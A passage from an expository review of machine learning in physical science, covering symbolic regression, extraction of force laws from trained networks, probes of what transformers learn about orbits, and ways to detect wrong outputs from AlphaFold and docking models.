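Udrescu and Tegmark tried the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all of them, while earlier publicly available software found 71. On a harder set, the success rate rose from 15 to 90 percent. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe a second version that could find more general ways to split a formula and typically tolerated far more noise.

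These were large advances at the time, but the task was easier than discovery. Cranmer points out that the Feynman equations came with the relevant physical constants listed, whereas the original discoverers had to find those too. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) adds that such searches still depend on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates. A planet's path is a simple ellipse when measured from the Sun but a complicated series of loops when measured from the Earth.

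Theory can also help after the search. *AI Descartes* (2021) describes a system that finds several formulas with similar errors, then uses logical reasoning from known principles to choose between them. This let it recover Kepler's third law and Einstein's formula for time dilation from few data points.

### Equations for networks of interacting parts

All these methods struggle with systems such as power grids or groups of genes, in which hundreds of parts affect one another. If each part has its own variable, a formula for the whole system becomes too long to find. In *Discovering network dynamics with neural symbolic regression* (*Nature Computational Science*, 2025), Yu, Ding and Li avoid this with ND2, a method that assumes every part follows the same rule and searches for that one rule.

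One of their examples is the Kuramoto model, which describes oscillators that pull one another into step. Each oscillator i has a phase xᵢ, meaning its position in its cycle, and a natural speed ωᵢ. Its phase changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sin(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if oscillator j affects oscillator i and 0 otherwise, and Σⱼ sums over every j. ND2 represents the interaction with three operators. For each connection, one operator takes the phase of the oscillator where the connection starts and another takes the phase of the oscillator where it ends. The third adds up the results for all connections arriving at an oscillator.

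For example, suppose oscillators 1, 2 and 3 have phases of 0, 90 and 30 degrees, and oscillators 2 and 3 both affect oscillator 1. The phase differences are 90 and 30 degrees, their sines are 1 and 0.5, and the total effect on oscillator 1 is 1.5. The formula for this interaction needs only seven symbols, whether there are three oscillators or 236, as in the map of northern Europe's power grid that Yu and colleagues used. This is what they mean by reducing a search over a high-dimensional network to an equivalent one-dimensional problem.

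Even the reduced search was too slow, so they trained a neural network on a million random formulas, each with a made-up set of connections and matching data. It learned to suggest which symbol should come next in an unfinished formula. A search program tries the most promising suggestions, fits the constants and gives each complete formula a reward:

reward = ηᶜ / (1 + error/variance)

Here c is the formula's length and η is a number no greater than 1. If η is below 1, each extra symbol lowers the reward unless it reduces the error enough to compensate. The network's suggestions made the search roughly a thousand times faster.

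ND2 recovered the correct formulas for all ten simulated test systems. Three were coupled oscillators (the Kuramoto model and two versions of the Rössler model), two described brain activity (FitzHugh–Nagumo and Wilson–Cowan), and two described biochemistry (gene regulation, and other reactions with Michaelis–Menten dynamics). Two more described interacting species (Lotka–Volterra and a model of species that benefit one another), and one described an epidemic with reinfection. A method based on SINDy did worse because it could only use terms from its list. When the data were noisy or some connections were missing, ND2 did about as well as the SINDy-based method did with strong prior knowledge.

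Yu and colleagues then used real measurements of yeast genes, taken every 7 minutes for 119 minutes. The standard formula limits each gene's influence on another and then adds up the limited influences. ND2's formula adds up the influences first and then limits the total. Anyone can read the biological meaning of this difference from the equation. If one gene's influence on another is already near the limit, a second gene that pushes the same way adds little in the new formula, but could double the effect in the old one. The new formula reduced the prediction error by 60 percent. In a similar test on six species of bacteria, ND2's formula reduced the error by 56 percent.

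The yeast result is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentage. Nobody had measured the connections between the seven groups of genes, so ND2 had to fit them. By a rough count, the formula has 60 adjustable numbers for 126 measurements, so Hansen and Succi's ratio of data to parameters would be only about 2. The old formula has about as many, which makes the comparison between the two reasonably fair. Yu and colleagues also report that the new formula works for networks with other numbers of genes, but it could still be wrong even if it is better than the old one.

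They also acknowledge that when data are scarce or noisy, a simple function can fit as well as the true one. A person then has to choose from the list of candidates, although they suggest that language models might help. They wrote that they knew of no earlier symbolic regression method for complex networks, but Hu, Cui and Yang (2024) had described one in *Learning Interpretable Network Dynamics via Universal Neural Symbolic Regression*.

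Tsinghua University (2026), where Yu and colleagues work, quotes a commentary that calls the result a "Kepler moment" for AI in science and a step toward a "Newtonian moment". The comparison with Kepler is generous, because Kepler's third law covers every planet with one constant, whereas ND2 produced different formulas for the spread of COVID-19 in each of seven regions, from New York City to the whole world. Unlike the formula for China, the one for the United States includes the number of cases in neighbouring areas, a difference Yu and colleagues attribute to lockdowns and contact tracing. The formulas describe how the disease spread under particular policies, so they could be wrong if those policies changed.

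## Reading a law out of a trained network

AI Feynman searched the data for a formula, using a neural network as a temporary aid, whereas symbolic distillation searches the trained network itself. It replaces part of the network with a short formula that approximates it, in the hope that the formula is also a law of nature. The method has recovered several known laws, but only from networks that people had designed with some physics in mind. A network designed without that help predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of containing the law of gravity.

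### Giving each part of the network one job

A formula for a whole network would usually be far too long to find or read. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses graph networks, whose parts do separate jobs. In a graph network for moving particles, one small network takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. A second small network takes the sum of the messages arriving at a particle, along with that particle's own properties, and outputs the particle's acceleration.

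A physicist would similarly find the force between each pair of particles, add up the forces on each particle, and divide by its mass. But training only penalises errors in the accelerations, so a message need not be a force and can be any list of numbers that leads to the right answer.

Cranmer and colleagues made the messages resemble forces by keeping them short. They reasoned from the fact that forces add up. If the network gives the right acceleration for any number of particles, applying its second part to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. Linear functions, such as rotations and stretches, have this property. If a message has as many numbers as space has dimensions, the function can be reversed, so every message must be a rotated or stretched copy of the force. Messages of 100 numbers could represent the force in many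 other ways.

They tested this on simulations of four or eight particles. One network had messages of 100 numbers with no restriction. Another, the bottleneck, had only two or three. Two more started with 100 or more, and a penalty during training discouraged them from using numbers they did not need. After training, the researchers recorded what went into and came out of the message network and ran symbolic regression on the record. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, one of the numbers in the message was

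0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and r is the distance. Apart from small errors, this expression equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r), a fixed weighted sum of the two components of the spring force. The second factor is zero when r is 1, the springs' natural length.

The eight tests covered four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. Symbolic regression recovered the right law in all eight tests from the bottleneck network, in six from the network with a penalty on message size, in four from the network with the other penalty, and in none from the unrestricted network.

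Dividing the network also makes the search practical because, as with AI Feynman, two short formulas are much easier to find than one long one. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw positions of six particles without a network, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

### A formula for dark matter

In those tests the researchers already knew the answer. They also tried a problem with no known formula, using a simulated universe that contained 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict the overdensity δ at each halo, or how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. Training with the size penalty left only one of the 100 numbers in each message in use. Symbolic regression then gave

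δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and the C's are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the masses of all neighbours within a fixed distance.

The new formula is more like the old one than it looks. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so for distant neighbours, doubling the distance divides a neighbour's weight by more than a million. In effect, the sum has a cutoff too. Some of the improvement may have come from fitting the cutoff's position to the data. The new formula also has seven fitted constants, while the old one has three.

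To compare the formula with the network it came from, Cranmer and colleagues removed the halos with δ above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. Symbolic regression found the same form again. On the halos used for training, the network had an error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the removed halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula therefore generalized better than the network, although every halo came from the same simulation.

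### SymTorch

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turned the method into a software package for PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks. The user marks part of a trained network, and the package records that part's inputs and outputs and passes them to PySR. It can then replace that part with the chosen formula and continue training the rest of the network.

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle tests in two dimensions with a new way of shortening the messages. During training, they gradually removed the message components that varied least. This gave the right form of the force law for all eight components they examined, although one had a small unwanted constant and another lacked a term. They say users no longer need to know the number of dimensions in advance, but they also describe stopping the removal when the messages have as many components as the system has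 dimensions.

Their other results varied between experiments. In 2020, the less successful of the two penalties led to the 1/r force law in two dimensions but not to the 1/r² law. The reverse happened with the same kind of penalty in 2026.

The recovered formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² laws also left out the mass of the particle that feels the force. Tan and colleagues explain that the message network can output accelerations instead of forces, in which case the second network only passes them on. Both arrangements give identical predictions, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

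In another experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed the three variables of Lorenz's convection model into ten artificial measurements. They trained a network to compress the measurements back to three variables and predict how those change, then distilled formulas from the network. On data from the training trajectory, the network had about half the squared error of the formulas, but averaged over 200 new trajectories, the formulas did much better.

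However, those formulas don't look like Lorenz's model. They contain 21 fitted constants, whereas Lorenz's equations have three. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the network using its own mixture of the variables and learning the motion only approximately. The approximation must be part of the explanation, because two of the three distilled formulas contain products of three variables. Lorenz's equations multiply at most two together, and remixing the variables linearly cannot change that.

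SymTorch also found exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator from ten data points each. The researchers had supplied the governing equations through penalties in the loss, so the package recovered solutions to known laws, not the laws themselves. In another test, they replaced between one and seven layers of a small language model with formulas. The model ran 2 to 19 percent faster but predicted text somewhat less well. The formulas explain little about the model because they use abstract combinations of a layer's inputs.

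Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the search becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and that some parts of a network may be too complicated for any short formula to describe accurately. They also warn that without suitable constraints, a network may split one function across several parts, so a formula distilled from any one of them would have no physical meaning.

### Gravity and the masses of the planets

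Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets, and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms) from NASA's Horizons service. The data covered 1980 to 2013 in 30-minute steps. They trained on the first 30 years and tested on the last three.

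They left less to the network than Cranmer and colleagues had. Newton's third law was built in, so the message from one body to another was always equal and opposite to the message in the other direction. So was his second law:

acceleration of body i = (sum of messages to i) / vᵢ

The term vᵢ is a single adjustable number for each body. Dividing by it makes it act as a mass and the messages act as forces, which removes the ambiguity that Tan and colleagues later described. The network received only the displacements between bodies, so moving the whole solar system could not change its output. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training to discourage the network from treating any direction as special, and used logarithms to handle the huge range of distances and forces. The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, as well as every mass except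 the Sun's, which the researchers fixed at 1.

PySR tested over a hundred million formulas against the trained message network. The one with the best balance of accuracy and length was Newton's law of gravitation:

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

The bold **r** is the displacement between the bodies. Dividing it by r³ gives a force that points along the line between them and weakens with the square of the distance.

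The formula was much more accurate than the network it came from. The network's average squared error was about 0.2 percent of the squared acceleration, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5 percent, and its simulated orbits went wrong after several months. The learned masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the message network with the formula and refitted the masses, that error fell to 1.6 percent, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

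The masses of Mercury and Venus remained hard to estimate because a planet's mass affects only the motion of other bodies, and these two planets have no moons. The gravitational pull on a planet is proportional to its own mass, so the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration.

Horizons provides positions calculated from a gravitational model that astronomers have fitted to observations, although Lemos and colleagues describe the data themselves as observations. The data were therefore unusually clean and already obeyed the law that the search was meant to find, which made the task easier than Kepler's and Newton's. The data also included the relativistic shift in Mercury's orbit, which is too small for a network with errors of several percent to detect.

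### Dusty plasma: something new

*Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023), a study from Emory University, is a better candidate for new physics. The team studied dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it, which is also found in Saturn's rings. They suspended between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions with a laser. A magnet kept the spheres swirling, so the data covered many different distances between them.

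The model assumes that a sphere's horizontal acceleration is the sum of three effects:

acceleration = pushes from other spheres + push from the surroundings − γ × velocity

The last term is drag from the gas. Three networks, trained together, supply the pair forces, the force from the surroundings and the drag coefficient γ. The pair network takes the horizontal separation, the heights of both spheres and a label for each sphere's size. The researchers did not know the sizes, but heavier spheres float lower, so they used each sphere's average height as its label.

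On data kept out of training, the model accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in acceleration in all five experiments. Yu and colleagues point out that this shows only that the three effects add up correctly, since an error in one could cancel an error in another. They therefore calculated each sphere's mass once from the drag and once from the pair forces, and the two results agreed. This agreement is much better evidence than the test score that the model had separated the effects properly.

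Physicists had known for years that two spheres can exert unequal forces on each other, because ions streaming down past each sphere leave a wake beneath it that attracts other spheres. For two nearly identical spheres at different heights, the model gave one force about twice the other at the shortest distance. The model added measurements for individual pairs of unlike spheres. It could not have found unequal forces if it had Newton's third law built in, as the network of Lemos and colleagues did. The forces between the spheres need not be equal, because the ions, which the model leaves out, carry the rest of the momentum.

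Theorists usually assume that the screening length, the distance over which plasma weakens the repulsion between spheres, depends on the plasma alone. Yu and colleagues found that it was longer for larger spheres. A second standard assumption, from the simplest theory, is that a sphere's charge is proportional to its mass to the power 1/3, so a sphere eight times as heavy should carry twice the charge. The measured power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, and at 0.80 the heavier sphere would carry more than five times the charge. The power rose with gas pressure, but the five experiments covered only three pressures.

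Yu and colleagues fitted the standard formula for screened repulsion to the network's forces and examined how the formula's constants behaved. The fit had small but systematic errors, so the formula is not exactly right, and they advise care in interpreting the charge and the screening length. The study found places where accepted theory fails, but it did not produce a better law.

### Accurate orbits without the law

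All these networks had a physical structure that people had chosen. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network without one in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the source of the orbit experiment that Coveney and Highfield cite. They used a transformer, the design behind large language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. It had 109 million weights and was trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were accurate. One step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

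To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. The way a network fills in the gaps in a small dataset therefore shows what it prefers. The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples, a counter that moves left or right, or stays put, on a row of five squares:

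1. Choose the state that should matter. Here it is the square where the counter ends up.
2. Create 100 small datasets. In each one, give every square a random label, 0 or 1, and attach that label to sequences of moves that end there.
3. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset.
4. Ask each copy to label new sequences.
5. Compare the labels across all the copies. Sequences that end on the same square should get the same label, and sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones.

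A square missing from a dataset has no single right answer, so the probe measures consistency rather than accuracy. For orbits, the state consists of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses, and the labels are random linear functions of it. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with simple models that received the true state as input. The results would have lain along a straight line if the transformer had generalised from the state, but they were far from it. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

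The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions for five random samples, which they call galaxies. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². PySR returned these:

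| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple model that was given the true state and averaged the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered the correct law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the procedure could find it.

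PySR returns its best formula for any set of numbers, and it could choose from sines, cosines and exponentials, so the formulas in the table should not be taken as laws that the transformer uses. Five samples of the transformer's predictions led to five unrelated formulas, and this inconsistency counts against the transformer.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the simple model received the masses, while the transformer received only positions. Planets in these simulations did not attract one another, so a planet's path contained almost no information about its own mass, as with Mercury and Venus. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including two known forces from every test system in the training examples. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet, which removed the effect of mass. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of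 bodies with similar masses, and PySR gave m₁/eʳ. Missing masses therefore cannot explain the whole failure.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but in the probe it was no better than an untrained transformer at treating different routes to the same board alike. It tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. It had still learned something about the board that helped when it was trained further to identify which colour had more pieces. It was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer that started untrained.

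Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a few force values from simulated orbits and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. This is weak evidence, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team changed three things in that setup.

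The first was how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin like a word. When training starts, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two, so the network has to learn from examples that they are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network with linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of its internal numbers to a chosen quantity. R² measures the fit, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The best R² for a planet's coordinates was only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary continuous coordinates.

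With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated until simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data.

Even then, the force did not appear clearly inside the network until they also shortened its memory. Newton's laws need only the two latest positions to find the next one, at least for short time steps:

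next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A transformer given 100 earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. Linear probes suggest that the model did this. With 100 positions, the probes recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

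This shows that a transformer does not need a graph network's built-in structure to represent a force. But the force result is less impressive than its R² makes it look. By the equation above, acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A network that receives two of these and accurately predicts the third will have something close to the force's components available in its internal numbers, however it makes the prediction. The force's strength is harder to get this way because it is not a weighted sum of positions.

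Liu and colleagues also had an easier problem. A single planet orbited a Sun whose mass never changed, so their network did not have to learn how force depends on mass. They did not extract an equation, and they acknowledge that a linear probe can find only a quantity that someone has thought to look for. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that probes cannot show which quantities inside a network it uses. Liu and colleagues' reply explains much of the original failure, but it does not show that the repaired network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

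### Whether accurate prediction shows that a network contains the law

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that people can extract the law from a network. In Cranmer and colleagues' three-dimensional simulations of charged particles, the graph network with the lowest prediction error (0.94) had messages that were almost unrelated to the true force, with an R² of 0.002. The bottleneck network had a slightly higher error (0.99) and an R² of 0.98. The researchers compared only the most variable numbers in the messages, so the first network may have stored the force in a scattered form. But someone who chose between the two by test score would have picked the one from which nobody could extract the law. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks with longer memories predicted orbits more accurately but represented the force less well.

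Every success relied on prior physical knowledge. Lemos and colleagues supplied two of Newton's laws of motion. Cranmer and colleagues supplied less, mainly the idea that particles interact in pairs and the effects add up, though they also gave the symbolic search the distances between particles. Yu and colleagues knew how drag works and had a standard formula for the repulsion. Liu and colleagues used the most general assumptions but chose a memory of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation.

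The results are not circular, because prior knowledge determined where in the network a law could appear, but the data determined what the law was. The graph networks had no built-in rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the plasma model had none that screening depends on size. For an unfamiliar system, researchers would have to guess the right structure first, and a good test score would not show whether they had guessed correctly. The Emory team's two independent estimates of mass are a more useful check, because they could have disagreed even if every prediction had been accurate.

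## How a wrong output is noticed, with protein structure as the test

Critics of opaque models argue that people can't find the faulty step in a calculation they can't follow. Defenders answer that even with explicit models, people seldom catch errors that way and mostly compare the output with something else. Protein structure is a fair test for both sides because experimenters keep publishing structures that were not in a network's training data, and known physics rules out many wrong answers.

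### How solvers and networks fail

The failures of a physics-based solver are often easy to see. If its time steps are too long, errors can grow at every step until the numbers are absurd. Many solvers also reach each answer by successive approximation. If the approximations never settle, the program stops and reports that it has not converged.

A slow drift in energy is less obvious, but anyone can check for it. The simplest way to simulate a pendulum is to treat its velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. For small swings, a step of length h then multiplies the energy by

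1 + (g/L)h²

In a simulation of a one-metre pendulum with steps of a hundredth of a second, the energy grows by a factor of 1.00098 per step. After ten seconds, or a thousand steps, it has grown by a factor of 2.7. A frictionless pendulum cannot gain energy, so the simulation must be wrong. Halving the step cuts the growth over the same ten seconds to a factor of 1.6, and a result that depends so much on the step size is not yet a solution of the equation.

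These signs all come from errors in the arithmetic, so none of them appears when the equation leaves something out. A pendulum simulation that omits air resistance can run stably, converge and conserve energy while the real pendulum slows down.

A network that makes a single prediction doesn't give even the arithmetical signs of an error. It performs the same operations for every input, so it can't fail to converge, and training makes its outputs tend to resemble the training examples. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* gives an example. Zovegalisib, an experimental cancer drug, binds in a side pocket of a protein called PI3Kα. Every model in the comparison put it in the protein's main pocket, about 16 ångströms (Å) away. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring atoms in a molecule are usually 1 to 2 Å apart. The wrong answer looked ordinary because the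 models got the protein's overall shape right and many drugs do bind in the main pocket of such proteins.

### Checks that do not require reading the model

People can check an output against rules that any right answer must obey, such as conservation of energy for a motion or normal bond lengths for a molecule. A violation proves that something is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that the output is right. For example, a Hamiltonian network with the wrong value of g still conserves its own energy perfectly.

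Another method is to train several networks from different random starts, or with different designs, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The two pendulum networks that fitted swings below 20 degrees equally well predict different periods for a swing of 90 degrees, 2.13 and 2.07 seconds. The gap is a sign that the data do not determine the answer. But the true period is 2.37 seconds, well above both predictions. Networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

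A network can also have an extra output that estimates the error in its main prediction. Researchers train this output on cases where they know the answer and can calculate the real error. This confidence score is also a learned prediction, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the main prediction.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose researchers have 99 measured swings that they kept out of the pendulum network's training. They calculate the network's error on each, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and decide that they can accept a miss rate of 10 percent. The method then picks out the error with the rank

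(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

If the 90th smallest error is 0.02 seconds, the interval for each new prediction extends 0.02 seconds on either side. A prediction of 2.01 seconds has an interval of 1.99 to 2.03 seconds.

We can see why this works by ranking the unknown error on the next swing together with the 99 known ones. If all 100 swings come from the same source in no special order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true period. So the method guarantees that at least 90 percent of new cases will fall within their intervals, provided that they come from the same source as the held-out cases. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works, so the method suits opaque models.

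The 90 percent is an average over all cases. If one swing in ten is wide, the intervals could contain the true period for only half of the wide swings and 94 percent of the narrow ones, and the total would still be about 90 percent. The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ in kind from the earlier ones. If the 99 swings were all below 20 degrees and the next one is 90 degrees, its error is likely to be the largest of the hundred. The first network would give an interval of 2.11 to 2.15 seconds, and the procedure would give no sign that the true value, 2.37 seconds, lies outside it.

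### AlphaFold's confidence score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. Each of the 20 common kinds of residue has its own side chain, which sticks out from the backbone. Experimenters find the shape mostly by X-ray crystallography, which maps the electrons in a crystal of the protein. They deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

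Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive. The network takes in a protein's sequence of residues and similar sequences from other organisms. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so comparing the sequences gives strong hints about the shape.

AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score between 0 and 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours would match an experimental structure. To calculate the true score, researchers find the share of those distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then average the four shares. If the shares are 60, 80, 90 and 100 percent, the true score is 82.5. The network learns to estimate this score without the experimental structure.

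*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaFold's predictions with recent crystal structures. The errors in the table are distances between the predicted and experimental positions of each residue's central carbon atom.

| Confidence score | Median error | Share of errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
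| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones. But even in the top group, one residue in ten was off by more than the length of a typical bond. Some of this difference could be real variation, since proteins are flexible. For comparison, Terwilliger and colleagues took pairs of crystals in which the same protein was packed differently. Only 5 percent of residues differed by more than 2 Å, and the median difference was 0.3 Å.

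They also considered whether the deposited structures might be wrong and AlphaFold right, using electron maps of 102 proteins calculated without any information from those structures. Among residues that scored at least 70, a fifth of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the deposited ones, and 7 percent of all the predicted side chains were clearly incompatible with the map. For the paired crystals, 2 percent were clearly incompatible. Beisbart's view that we should believe the next AlphaFold prediction is an excellent approximation therefore holds for most backbones, but a chemist who has to know the exact position of one side chain needs experimental data.

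pLDDT also misses some errors because it is local. Two halves of a protein can each be nearly perfect and still be at the wrong angle to each other. In the predictions that Terwilliger and colleagues examined, the distance between two residues was typically off by 0.1 Å if they were close together but by 0.7 Å if they were about 50 Å apart. AlphaFold provides a separate score for the relative position of distant parts.

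Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew them as long, loose ribbons that no biologist would mistake for a real structure. Early versions of AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, introduced a new kind of error by filling these regions with compact structure that does not exist. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by diffusion, a method that starts with randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness in steps. The developers reported that the invented structure usually had low confidence scores, so users who checked the scores could still catch it. Users who looked only at the picture no longer had the ribbons, which had been an unintended warning sign. The developers reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, including the ribbons, to the training data.

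### Physical checks on docked molecules

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. Conventional docking programs such as AutoDock Vina and Gold try many positions, or poses, and score each one with a formula that rewards attractive contacts and penalises overlapping atoms. By early 2023 several research groups had reported that their neural networks did this better. Their evidence was the share of predicted poses in which the ligand's atoms were, on average, within 2 Å of their experimental positions.

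Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, pointed out that a pose can pass this test and still be physically impossible. They wrote a program that checks, among other things, that:

- the ligand has the same bonds and handedness as the molecule the user asked for;
- bond lengths and angles are within 25 percent of their normal limits;
- aromatic rings, which should be flat, have every atom within 0.25 Å of a plane;
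- no ligand atom is closer to a protein atom than 75 percent of the sum of their radii;
- the ligand's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule.

On an older set of 85 complexes, many of which were in the networks' training data, the network DiffDock placed 72 percent of ligands within 2 Å, compared with 67 percent for Gold and 58 percent for Vina. When Buttenschoen and colleagues also required the poses to pass every check, DiffDock fell to 47 percent, Gold to 64 and Vina to 56. Another network, TankBind, fell from 59 percent to 6. On 308 newer complexes that none of the networks had trained on, Vina scored 58 percent, Gold 55 and DiffDock 12.

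The conventional programs had an advantage because they searched only a region around the known binding site, while DiffDock had to search the whole protein. But that cannot explain the bent rings or stretched bonds in the networks' poses. Adjusting these poses with a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms, repaired many of them, which suggests that the networks had not learned some of the physics in those formulas.

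These failures were easy to detect and fairly easy to fix. Boltz-1x, a version of a later network, applies simple physical penalties while it generates a structure. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that the penalties removed most of the impossible geometry but did not increase the share of ligands in the right place. The network still did worse on unfamiliar complexes than on familiar ones. Like constraints that researchers build in before training, the penalties removed a class of errors that could have alerted users to other errors in the same structure.

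### Altering the binding site

AlphaFold 3 and several similar networks predict a protein's shape and the position of its ligand together, which researchers call co-folding. On a version of the PoseBusters set, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands correctly without being told the binding site, while the docking program Vina placed about 60 percent correctly with that information. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such results come from the forces between atoms or from recognising familiar proteins. They changed a protein so that its ligand should no longer bind, then checked whether the prediction changed.

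Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. In three versions of the protein, they replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. The first version used glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom, and this removed nearly all the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring filled the binding pocket. The third replaced each residue with one very different in size and polarity, for example a small alanine with a large tryptophan.

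They also simulated the altered proteins with a force field, adding an artificial push to move the ATP in and out of the pocket. They then corrected for the push to estimate how often ATP would be bound.

| Replacement residues | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Where the networks put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | Within 0.2 to 2.2 Å of the true position |
| Glycine | 42% | In much the same position, for all four |
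| Phenylalanine | 0% | Fully in the pocket for RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1; shifted but still drawn to the pocket for AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 |
| Very different residues | 0% | In the original pocket, in much the same position |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first seems, because leaving the ATP in place was not clearly a mistake. In the simulation, ATP still bound 42 percent of the time because it kept some contacts with the protein's backbone. The other two results are hard to defend. Several of those structures had overlapping atoms, which a check like PoseBusters would catch.

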